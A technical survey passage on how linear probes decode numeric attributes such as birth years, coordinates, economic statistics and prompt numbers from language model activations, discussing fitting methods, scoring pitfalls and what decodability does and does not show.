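# Linear decodability of numeric attributes from language model activations

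## What a linear probe for a number measures

Linear decodability is the degree to which a simple formula can predict a quantity from the numbers inside a neural network. The formula, called a linear probe, multiplies each internal number by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Researchers have fitted such probes to language models to predict people's birth years, the latitudes of cities, the size of numbers in arithmetic problems and the user's age. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, often treat a successful probe as evidence that a model holds organised knowledge of the world. The strength of that evidence depends on the data and on how the probe is fitted and scored.

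The word "probe" dates from 2016. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. They trained the probes separately from the networks so that measuring a network could not alter it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea slightly further back, to 2015 work on vectors for single words. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) applied probes to continuous quantities, predicting coordinates and dates for six collections of names and headlines, each with roughly 20,000 to 40,000 entries. It mainly studied Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Much stronger models exist now, but probing requires access to a model's activations, so most of the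 detailed evidence comes from small open models of that generation.

### From a name to a predicted year

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

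Each layer takes a token's vector as input and adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, it has 4,096 entries.

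Now take the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" for 8,000 people with birth years between 1900 and 1999. With Popper's name in the slot, the model works through the tokens of "Karl Popper", and by the last of them attention has had the chance to combine the pieces. The experimenter saves the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at that token, at layer 8. The words "was born in 19" cannot affect these numbers, because in a model of this kind information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The experimenter does the same for thousands of other people, pairs each activation with the person's true birth year, and fits the weights. The prediction for Popper is then

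ŷ = w·a + b

where a is his activation, w·a stands for the sum of 4,096 products (first weight times first entry, and so on), and b is a constant. Geometrically, the weights pick out one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the prediction depends only on how far the activation lies along it.

A linear probe measures whether a model's layers have put a quantity into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. The probe is kept simple because a full name usually identifies a person, so the input already determines the birth year in the information-theoretic sense, and a powerful enough predictor could learn to look it up without any help from the model. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and format with a photograph of a lion. The raw file, printed in hexadecimal, holds at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help someone standing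 in front of the animal. Processing cannot add information about the input, yet linear probes in their image networks generally did better at deeper layers. In Popper's case, the model's trained parameters have to supply most of the answer, since the spelling of an unfamiliar name gives only hints of a date.

### Scoring the prediction

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (y − ŷ)² over the people tested, with y the true value. It comes in squared years, or squared metres, and so does not compare well across attributes. The usual score divides the unit out:

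R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. If the experimenter rescales the target to have variance one, as Emneby and colleagues did, R² is 1 minus the MSE, so an MSE of 0.28 corresponds to an R² of about 0.72. Because the denominator is the spread of the tested values, the same typical error can give a high or a low R² depending on which values the experimenter chose.

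Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of predictions with the order of true values. Suppose three people were born in 1900, 1950 and 1999 and a probe predicts 1950, 1951 and 1952. The order is perfect, so the rank correlation is 1, but the R² is about 0.04. A wide gap between the two scores usually means the probe recovers the order of the values but not their scale.

### Three ways to fit the weights

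Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the w and b that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training examples. This sum is the only criterion, so a weight can be arbitrarily large if that reduces the error even slightly.

Ridge regression minimizes the same sum plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. When λ is zero, this is OLS, and as λ grows, the weights shrink. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ without using the test data, by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others. The penalty also redistributes weight among directions, and how it does so matters a good deal for whether a probe finds anything the model uses. A later section gives the formula for this redistribution.

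Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction along which the activations vary most strongly with the target, repeats this on what remains until it has a chosen number k of directions, and predicts the target from those k coordinates alone. Principal component analysis instead selects the directions of greatest variance, whether or not they are related to the target. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used PLS on Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 entries, and obtained an R² of 0.91 for birth year with seven directions. They fitted to the year the model gave when asked, right or wrong, whereas Emneby and colleagues fitted to the true year. They had only 1,000 people per attribute. With fewer examples than activation entries, OLS can generally fit any list of 1,000 years exactly, so some restriction of this kind was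 necessary.

### Why the score needs unseen data

A probe can still fit noise when examples outnumber activation entries, though it no longer reproduces the targets exactly. An OLS probe on the same 4,096 entries, fitted to 8,000 random numbers instead of the birth years, will explain about 4,096/7,999, or 51%, of the variance in the examples used for fitting. This happens because the 8,000 targets, with their mean subtracted, form a vector in a 7,999-dimensional space, and the probe's possible predictions form a 4,096-dimensional subspace of it. On average, the share of a random vector's squared length that lies in a subspace equals the subspace's share of the dimensions. On new people, the probe explains none of the variance, and its R² would be around −1 for roughly Gaussian activations, because its weights carry the noise of the training targets into every prediction.

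Real birth years show the same effect. When Emneby and colleagues fitted probes on 80% of their prompts and tested them on the other 20%, the OLS error rose from 0.05 on the training part to 0.38 on the held-out part. The error of ridge regression, with a penalty chosen for a different purpose, rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In textbook theory, the held-out error of OLS is roughly (n/(n − p))² times its training error, for n examples and p weights. With 6,400 examples and 4,096 weights, that factor is 7.7, and the observed ratio is 7.6. Having too many weights for the number of people is enough to explain the gap, without anything specific to language models.

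Researchers also check for this by fitting the probe to scrambled labels. Belinkov describes a version by Hewitt and Liang, who subtract the score on random labels from the score on real ones and call the difference selectivity. Heinzerling and Inui repeated their PLS fits on shuffled values and found no predictive directions.

Held-out data can still overstate a probe's performance if the experimenter also uses them to make choices, commonly the choice of layer. A model has dozens of layers, each with its own probe, and the highest of their noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best validation accuracy across the layers of Llama-2-Chat-13B, which for a user's age is 0.98 on 800 conversations. The standard error of that figure is about half a percentage point. If all forty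 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would overstate the true accuracy by about one point. The real overestimate is probably smaller, because every layer's probe is tested on the same conversations. Choosing the layer this way is harmless here, but it would not be with a test set of fifty people and a middling R². Experimenters can avoid the problem by splitting the data into three parts, fitting the probe on one, choosing the layer and the penalty on another, and reporting the score on the last. Heinzerling and Inui chose their layer on a separate development set in this way.

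Splitting people at random also has a weakness, because people with the same birth year end up on both sides of the split. The effect on the score is discussed later.

### Recalled, written or inferred

Papers on "numeric representations" cover at least three different tasks, and a good score means something different in each.

Popper's birth year is a recalled value. The prompt contains his name but no date before the probed token, so the model must supply the year from its training. The values for Gurnee and Tegmark's place names and historical figures are also recalled. In their simplest condition, the input was just the name and a start-of-text marker.

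In other experiments, the prompt contains the number. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama-2 and Mistral-7B questions of the form "What is the sum of {a} and {b}?" with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained ridge probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports an R² above 0.998 for a similar task on Mistral-7B with decimal and scientific notation mixed together. Since the digits are in the prompt, the information is available to the model, and the open question is whether the model converts the digits into a magnitude, and how precisely. Zhu and colleagues found very high R² at every layer, yet fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1% of the true number.

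The third kind of value is one that the text only hints at, such as a user's age. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat-13B write conversations in which the user played a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. They appended "I think the age of this user is" and took the activation at the last token. Their probes classify users into these four age brackets and do not estimate age in years. The probes may be detecting the cues in the text rather than an age the model inferred from them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that counts of words and letter sequences predicted the age bracket equally well without a language model. Text statistics provide some information about a recalled birth year, but less. Results also vary with the conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes for user traits on two other datasets beat simple guessing only in some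 of the later layers.

### Prediction, representation and use

A high R² on properly held-out people shows that the value can be predicted from the activations. Authors often add that the model represents or uses the value, but those claims need further evidence.

Gurnee and Tegmark give a good example of how a probe can predict a number that the model doesn't represent. A model might encode only which country a place is in, with a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A latitude probe could still score well by giving each feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, which would place every city near the middle of its country. The latitudes would come from the labels used to fit the probe, not from the model.

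Linear decodability shows that activations carry information about a property, which is only one of the conditions for representation in two philosophical accounts. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires that the system use the information for its task and that the activations could in principle get the property wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the last condition and offers four that are together sufficient: the state carries the information, the system can exploit it, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. In his example, a street map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printing factory had in stock, but it does not represent inks, because nobody's behaviour towards inks depends on it.

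Both definitions require that a representation be used in some way, which is stricter than ordinary practice in machine learning, where the word can mean almost any internal state. Even so, it is a separate claim that the model uses a particular direction to produce a particular answer. A model might represent birth years and use them for some questions but not for the one at hand, or the probe's weights might point in a different direction from the one that later layers depend on. A probe's accuracy can't rule out either possibility. Heinzerling and Inui fitted their probes to the model's own answers, but even then a good fit showed only that activations and answers vary together, not that the answers depend on the direction found. Testing for that dependence requires changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes to match.

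Zhu and colleagues found that the tokens where a number can be decoded are not always the ones that affect the model's answer. In Llama-2-7B, their probes could recover the first number of an addition problem at every token after it. In Mistral-7B, they replaced activations with those from a problem with a different first number. This changed the sum when they replaced early-layer activations at the digits, but had almost no effect at the ordinary words in between.

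## Reading known facts about people and places

Before 2023, researchers who tried to decode recalled values had mostly studied a few hundred well-known cities, using word vectors or small models, and found fairly weak correlations. Gurnee and Tegmark used far more names and much larger models, and later studies have built on their work.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Three of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets contain places: 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other sites around the world, 29,997 places in the contiguous United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contain dates: the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books, and the publication dates of 28,389 *New York Times* headlines. For the world places and the songs, films and books, they kept only entries whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years,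 because a model is unlikely to have learned much about a place that its training text barely mentions. They took the activation at the last token of each name and fitted a ridge probe at every layer.

At a layer 60% of the way through the model, the probe for world places reached an R² of 0.881 on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, 0.896 with 13 billion and 0.911 with 70 billion. R² also rose with each increase in size on the other five datasets, and headlines had the largest gain of all, from 0.564 to 0.746. Part of the improvement may come from the linear probe having more inputs in larger models, since activations have 4,096 entries in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

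Similar R² scores can correspond to very different errors in years, and the lowest of the three scores here, for headlines, goes with the smallest error. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, and the dataset includes at most 350 people from any decade. At that limit, its 37,539 people would fill at least 1,073 years, so the standard deviation of their death years must be at least about 310 years. The best R², 0.835, leaves 16.5% of the variance unexplained, so the root-mean-square error is at least 0.41 × 310, or roughly 125 years, though a few badly misplaced ancient figures could account for much of that. Release dates run only from 1950 to 2020, and if they were spread evenly, the best score of 0.885 would mean an error of about 7 years. For headlines, which span about a decade, a score of 0.746 would mean an error of about a year and a half.

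In every dataset the scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested Pythia, a family of open research models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found much lower scores than for Llama-2. They suspect the difference comes from the amount of training text, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for Llama-2. The two families also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training text.

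A linear probe can miss values that follow a curve through activation space. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained small neural networks with 256 hidden units on the same activations. The networks beat the linear probes by at most 0.02 in R², and in half of the 18 comparisons they scored lower, once by almost 0.1. Gurnee and Tegmark took the lack of improvement as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly. However, such a network can also approximate a linear function, so when it scores lower than a linear probe, it has probably overfitted. For Llama-2-7B, the network has about a million weights and was trained on fewer than 40,000 names. An overfitted network could miss curved structure in the activations.

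*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for such structure in the same data, using 29,503 artworks, 17,381 US places and, again, Llama-2-7B. Its probe fits several smooth functions of the year and the linear weights that predict each function's value from an activation, rather than predicting the year directly. A linear probe for the year can be accurate and still miss much of how activations vary with time.

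Asking for the fact explicitly, or adding that a place was in the United States or New York, made little or no difference to the probe's scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat, probably because capitals break a familiar name into unfamiliar tokens. For headlines, scores were better when the probe read a full stop added at the end instead of the last word, perhaps because the model stores a summary of the sentence there.

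### The weak result for New York City

The probe scored only 0.22 on places in New York City with the 7B model and 0.36 with the 70B model. *How High Is 0.6?* repeated the 7B measurement and obtained 0.218 against the original 0.219, so an error in the first analysis is unlikely. Many of the places are schools, churches and housing projects that appear in few texts.

Gurnee and Tegmark also scored each prediction by its proximity error, which is the share of all places whose predictions land closer to the true location than the place's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. The average for New York was 0.33 with the smallest model and 0.26 with the largest, compared with 0.07 for world places with both. Because the largest model did relatively well on New York, they suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. But spelling alone predicts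 the New York locations about as well as the 70B model's activations do, so even that model's score is weak evidence of a city map.

Names gave clues in the other datasets too. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the activation at the state's own name. A model can place this entry fairly well if it knows where Iowa is, even if it doesn't know where Dallas County is. The artworks came with their creators' names, which narrow the date to a career. Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by one creator on the same side of the train-test split so that the probe could not learn each creator's period from the labels. The world places also included far more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country, so the word "station" hinted at latitude.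 Such clues explain part of the score, since fixed word vectors reach 0.59 on the same world places in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), but Llama-2 scores well above that.

### How many directions an attribute needs

Heinzerling and Inui used PLS to look for the smallest number of directions that could predict an attribute. They took six properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 entities from the most popular tenth, ranked by a combination of links in Wikidata and length of the Wikipedia article. They put the names into questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" and took the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the model. The words "In what year was" come before that token, so they can influence the activation.

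Birth year was the easiest property to decode from Llama-2-13B, with an R² of 0.91. Death year followed at 0.84, then latitude at 0.82, and longitude and population at 0.79. Elevation was the hardest, at 0.43. It was also the hardest to decode from the three other models tested, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, with R² from 0.23 to 0.41.

The models may contain information about elevation despite the low score. Heinzerling and Inui fitted their probes to the model's own answers, and a question like "How high is Gozo?" has no obvious single answer because Gozo is an island. If a model answers such questions erratically, no probe can predict the answers well, even if the activation contains the true elevation. They also chose the layer and token from tests on birth year in Llama-2-7B and used the same relative depth everywhere, so elevation might be easier to read at another layer.

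For birth year in Llama-2-13B, four of the seven PLS components were enough for 95% of the peak score. Longitude needed the most components, with seventeen at the peak and six for 95%, while elevation peaked with three. Across all four models and six properties, two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the peak. Heinzerling and Inui compare this range with the 50 to 100 principal components in Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis, which needed more partly because the first several components separated kinds of entity, such as cities and landmarks.

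These counts do not measure how many dimensions a model uses to store a birth year. PLS adds its components into one weighted sum, so even a seven-component predictor uses a single direction in activation space. The first component is the direction along which activations vary most strongly with birth year, but other traits, such as profession, may also vary along it, and later components can correct for them. A high count may therefore reflect how much an attribute overlaps with other information. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, and a linear function cannot follow the jump.

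### The wealth of regions and companies

The closest evidence on wealth concerns places and firms. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) predicted 46 statistics for 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 US listed companies. They gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and took the activation at its last token. Their main results use ridge regression on layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. For the regional data, they held out whole groups of regions. For example, they tested each US county probe on counties from states that were not in its training data.

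One study compared a probe's predictions with the numbers the model wrote when completing a sentence. It scored both by Spearman rank correlation because the written answers included occasional outliers. The probe scored higher on most statistics, by the widest margin on the obscure ones.

| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
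| County personal income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| County mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Company total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Company market capitalization | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Company cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Company price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The model wrote the exact population for many large counties. For the other county statistics that Buckmann and colleagues plotted, its written answers clustered on a few values, while the probe's predictions were spread more like the real data but rarely matched the exact figure. Within states that have at least 50 counties, the probe usually ranked counties better than the written answers did, except by population, so its advantage did not come only from recognising which state a county was in.

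The probe had an advantage over the written answers because the experimenters fitted it to true values. With only 50 labelled examples, it already beat the written answers on nearly every statistic. Giving the model five worked examples in the prompt did not produce the same improvement, and a plain unfinished sentence was the best prompt on average. But when Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on all the other statistics in a dataset and tested it on one it had not seen, it usually did worse than the written answers. Training on unemployment in Britain and Europe and testing on the United States also did not beat the written answers on average. The activations apparently do not represent all these quantities on one common scale that a probe could learn once and reuse.

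Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". A more cautious reading is that the activations contain several related facts, perhaps how rural, rich or old a county is, and the probe combines them into an estimate that the model never makes. An experiment in *What can LLM tell us about cities?* (2024) gives this reading some support. Researchers asked a model to name features relevant to a statistic and write down their values, then fed those values to a conventional prediction program. Buckmann and colleagues report that this worked about as well as a linear regression on hidden activations. In that experiment, the program combined facts that the model could state.

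Longer reasoning did not close the gap between models' answers and probes either. Buckmann and colleagues compared Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason at length before answering. QwQ used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen. It did much better on the three county statistics where Qwen was weakest, but not consistently better on the others. A probe on Qwen's activations beat both models' answers on most statistics. Probe scores rose with model size, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

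In a further test, probes fitted to state-level statistics were applied to counties. With only 51 training examples, they did better than the models' written answers on most statistics. For population, though, the probes did worse than chance on the Llama models, but not on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. So a probe can rank counties by population almost as well as the model's own answers when trained on county data, yet fail when trained on state data.

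### Several numbers for one entity

If rich counties also tend to have few overdue mortgages, a probe fitted to either statistic could be picking up the other. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of overlap in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 32B). The researchers fitted PLS probes to Heinzerling and Inui's 1,000 examples per attribute. For testing, they assembled 402 people with known birth year, death year and first year of work, and 777 places with known area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude.

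Their main tool is partial correlation, which measures how closely a prediction ŷ follows a true value y once a third quantity z has been taken into account:

r(ŷ, y | z) = [r(ŷ, y) − r(ŷ, z) · r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(ŷ, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

Each r is a Spearman correlation. Takagi and colleagues call the result fidelity when y is the attribute used to fit the probe and z is another attribute, and contamination when y and z are swapped. A probe that reads only its own attribute has a contamination of zero.

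Birth year and first year of work are especially hard to separate, because their correlation across 8,094 people in Wikidata is 0.98. If a probe's predictions correlated at 0.90 with birth year and carried no separate information about when people started work, their correlation with the first year of work would still be 0.90 × 0.98, or 0.88. By the formula, the probe's fidelity would be only 0.38, even though it reads the right attribute and its contamination would be zero.

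The birth-year probes on Llama 3.1 8B came fairly close to this ideal, with fidelity above 0.3 and contamination below 0.2. Probes fitted to the first year of work had fidelity below 0.2 and contamination above 0.4, roughly as expected from a birth-year probe with the wrong label. They even predicted birth year better than the birth-year probes did. Among places, population probes had fidelity above 0.7 and contamination from area below 0.3, while area probes had fidelity below 0.6 and contamination from population above 0.4. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models encode commonly mentioned attributes more strongly and mix less common ones up with them.

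They also conclude that models exaggerate real correlations. In Wikidata, the correlation between area and population is 0.57. If a probe read only area, with some error, its predictions should correlate with population at less than 0.57. Some of the measured correlations were at least as high as the real ones, even though the probes recovered their own attributes imperfectly. The paper shows this for individual pairs of attributes and gives no average size for the exaggeration.

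The prompts may partly explain why a probe for one attribute also correlates with others. To test an area probe on population, Takagi and colleagues applied it to activations from questions about population. If the model uses one direction for the size of whatever number a question asks for, an area probe would pick up population in this test even if the model kept the two facts separate. There is some evidence of such a direction in the Llama models, where probes for people's attributes occasionally correlated moderately with the attributes of places. But the questions cannot explain the whole effect, because in Llama 3.1 8B the average correlation between a probe's predictions and attributes other than its own fell only from 0.25 to 0.21 when the prompt was just the name.

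Probes read an attribute more accurately when the prompt asked about that attribute. The average correlation in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.82 with a question and 0.74 with only the name. Buckmann and colleagues likewise got better results for regions when the prompt named the statistic. Gurnee and Tegmark found almost no such effect, probably because they read the activation at the name. The later studies read it at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the number.

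### Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

Takagi and colleagues then put other questions and answers before the test question. For example, a prompt might give the areas of Anaheim and Gdynia before asking for the area of Sapporo. These examples shifted the model's answers even though they were about other cities. The answers tended to be higher when the examples had a higher average, after controlling for the true value with partial correlation. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models. Being influenced by the examples is not always a mistake, since someone who does not know the area of Sapporo could reasonably take them as a hint about typical sizes.

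With eight examples in the prompt, the values decoded at the final question mark shifted in the same direction. The decoded value tracked the examples' average most closely in the middle layers of the Llama models, while the Qwen models had a second peak near the end. The decoded value was less closely linked to the model's written answer, and the difference was greater in the larger models. Larger models may correct for the distraction after the layer where the probe reads it, or the probe, which was fitted to questions without examples, may mix the numbers in the prompt with the value for Sapporo. In either case, the decoded number may differ from the model's answer. The results are correlations, so they do not show by how many years or square kilometres a typical value moves.

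### Height, age and net worth

No published linear probe appears to recover a named person's height or net worth from the name alone. Results on other attributes suggest that such a probe could score well by decoding correlated traits instead. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, with average heights of 178 and 165 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm within each sex. The difference between the averages contributes 42 cm² to the total variance of 91 cm², so a probe that decoded only sex would reach an R² of 0.46. Decoding profession as well would raise the score further if the sample included many basketball players and jockeys.

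An experimenter could detect this by scoring the probe separately within each sex and profession, much as Buckmann and colleagues ranked counties within states. A probe that only recognised groups would score no better than guessing each group's mean. Partial correlation would also help, but the version Takagi and colleagues used controls for one other trait at a time, and a person's height is related to several. Neither check would rule out the influence of a trait the experimenter had not recorded.

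The best available evidence about age comes from birth year. A living person's age on a given date is that date minus their birth date, so a probe for one can also predict the other after changing its sign and constant. Age at death would be a separate target.

Company assets and county incomes are poor substitutes for personal wealth. Listed companies publish their accounts, but most people's net worth is never published. A study of famous people would also have to separate wealth from fame, industry and country. It would probably need to predict the logarithm of net worth, as Buckmann and colleagues did for total assets, since a few billionaires would otherwise dominate the squared error.

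The newest models in these linear-probe studies date from 2024, and there appear to be no comparable scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) probes GPT, Qwen and Gemma models for latitude and longitude, but it uses nonlinear networks and descriptions of locations. Errors were lower for models that the researchers had tuned with location information than for untuned ones. This is weak evidence about whether a linear probe could recover coordinates from a place name in the untuned models.

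### Scores for named entities

The table below reports some scores as R² and others as Spearman correlations, which are not directly comparable. A probe's R² can be no higher than the square of the Pearson correlation between its predictions and the true values. If the Spearman and Pearson correlations are close, a Spearman score of 0.73 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.53.

| Attribute | Model | Sample | Split | Score | Source |
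|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world | Llama-2-7B / 70B | 39,585 places | Held-out places | R² 0.88 / 0.91 | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Coordinates, United States | Llama-2-7B / 70B | 29,997 places | Held-out places | R² 0.80 / 0.86 | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Coordinates, New York City | Llama-2-7B / 70B | 19,838 places | Held-out places, each building complex kept together | R² 0.22 / 0.36 | Gurnee and Tegmark |
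| Death year | Llama-2-7B / 70B | 37,539 people | Held-out people | R² 0.79 / 0.84 | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Release date | Llama-2-7B / 70B | 31,321 works | Held-out creators | R² 0.79 / 0.89 | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Headline date | Llama-2-7B / 70B | 28,389 headlines | Held-out headlines | R² 0.56 / 0.75 | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Birth year, as the model states it | Llama-2-13B | 1,000 people | Held-out people | R² 0.91 | Heinzerling and Inui |
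| Population, as the model states it | Llama-2-13B | 1,000 places | Held-out places | R² 0.79 | Heinzerling and Inui |
| Elevation, as the model states it | Llama-2-13B | 1,000 places | Held-out places | R² 0.43 | Heinzerling and Inui |
| Personal income per person | Llama 3 8B | 3,142 US counties | Held-out states | Spearman 0.73 | Buckmann and colleagues |
| Total assets | Llama 3 8B | 1,986 US companies | Held-out companies | Spearman 0.93 | Buckmann and colleagues |
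| Average over eight attributes | Llama 3.1 8B | 402 people and 777 places | Separate test set | Spearman 0.82 | Takagi and colleagues |
| A person's height or net worth | None found | – | – | – | – |

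## Reading numbers and traits given in the prompt

When the prompt contains a number, experimenters can test any value, not just the few thousand that belong to well-known people and places. Linear probes usually score very well here. Researchers disagree about how the numbers are arranged in activation space, because several different arrangements can give a linear probe a high R².

### Addition problems

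Zhu and colleagues used probes to predict the logarithms of numbers in addition problems, and got a very high R² at every layer of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because numbers of two to ten digits span about 30 doublings and most of the variation in their logarithms comes from length. Assuming numbers are spread evenly within each length, a probe that only counted digits would reach an R² of 0.99.

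At layer 0 of Llama-2-7B, the probe's predictions depended almost entirely on a number's length in tokens, forming a flat band for each length. By layer 10 the predictions followed the true values closely, but they became noisier again in the late layers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate.

R² also barely reflects the small errors that kept most predictions from coming within 1% of the true number. If the errors were normally distributed, R² would have to exceed 0.99999 for half the predictions to be that close.

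Small neural networks like those of Gurnee and Tegmark showed no clear advantage over the linear probes, so the imprecision probably does not come from a smooth curve that the linear probes missed. However, these networks may have overfitted too, since they had only 7,200 training problems.

### Two notations, and ordinary scientific text

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* uses questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" On these synthetic questions, a probe for Mistral-7B reached an R² above 0.998, with a median relative error of 2.3%. On numerals from arXiv papers, the best probe for the same model reached an R² of only 0.51, with a median error of 19%.

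The researchers offer two reasons for the difference. Numbers in papers play many roles, and the model may represent them in a different subspace for each role, so that no single direction would work for all of them. The synthetic probes also fit one narrow kind of prompt. A probe fitted to decimals had an R² of 0.56 when tested on scientific notation in the same questions, and a probe fitted to scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A probe fitted to both notations can do well by adding one direction that works for decimals to another that works for scientific notation, so its high score does not show that the model converts both into a common magnitude.

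The size of the errors on arXiv text supports the explanation about roles, because it suggests that the probe is probably fairly accurate on most numerals and very inaccurate on a minority. The median error is 19%, or about a quarter of a doubling. If the errors were normally distributed, that median and the R² of 0.51 would together imply that numbers in scientific papers typically differ from their average by a factor of only about 1.4, which is implausible.

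All the models could compare two numbers in the same notation perfectly. When the notations differed and the prompt included one worked example, the written answers of seven open models were right between 50% and 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A linear classifier on the activation at the end of the prompt was right at least 93% of the time.

| Model | Written answer | Written answer after fine-tuning | Linear classifier |
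|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 98.9% |

The classifier had an advantage because it learned from many labelled comparisons, while the model was given one. Fine-tuning the models on the same task closed most of the gap. Some of the original failures also had little to do with magnitude, since Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always gave the second number, whatever the values. GPT-4.1, a larger model whose activations outsiders cannot probe, answered 94% of the comparisons correctly without fine-tuning.

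The activations at the end of the prompt seem to contain a comparison, not just two noisy magnitudes. Decoding each number separately and comparing the results became less accurate once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and was no better than chance when they were within about 15%. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on such close pairs.

### A straight line or a compressed one

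In the simplest arrangement, numbers are evenly spaced along a straight line, so each step from n to n + 1 moves the activation by the same amount in the same direction. A linear probe would then recover every number, including those outside the range used for fitting. On a logarithmic line, each doubling moves the activation by the same amount, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000. A linear probe for the logarithm would work across the whole range, but a probe for the number itself would do worse as the range widened (see the next section).

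AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing of numbers in the activations of six small models. They chose numbers close to powers of ten, had each model copy them in a prompt with a few examples of copying, and recorded the activation just before each copy. They then projected the activations onto the direction of greatest variance and compared the gaps between successive powers of ten. The ratio of each gap to the one before would be 10 if the spacing were linear and 1 if it were logarithmic.

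The ratio was 1.05 for Mistral-7B, 0.83 for Llama-2-7B, 0.58 for GPT-2 Large and 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B, so the spacing was logarithmic or even more compressed. The ratio for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.14, but it means little because the projection ordered the numbers only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

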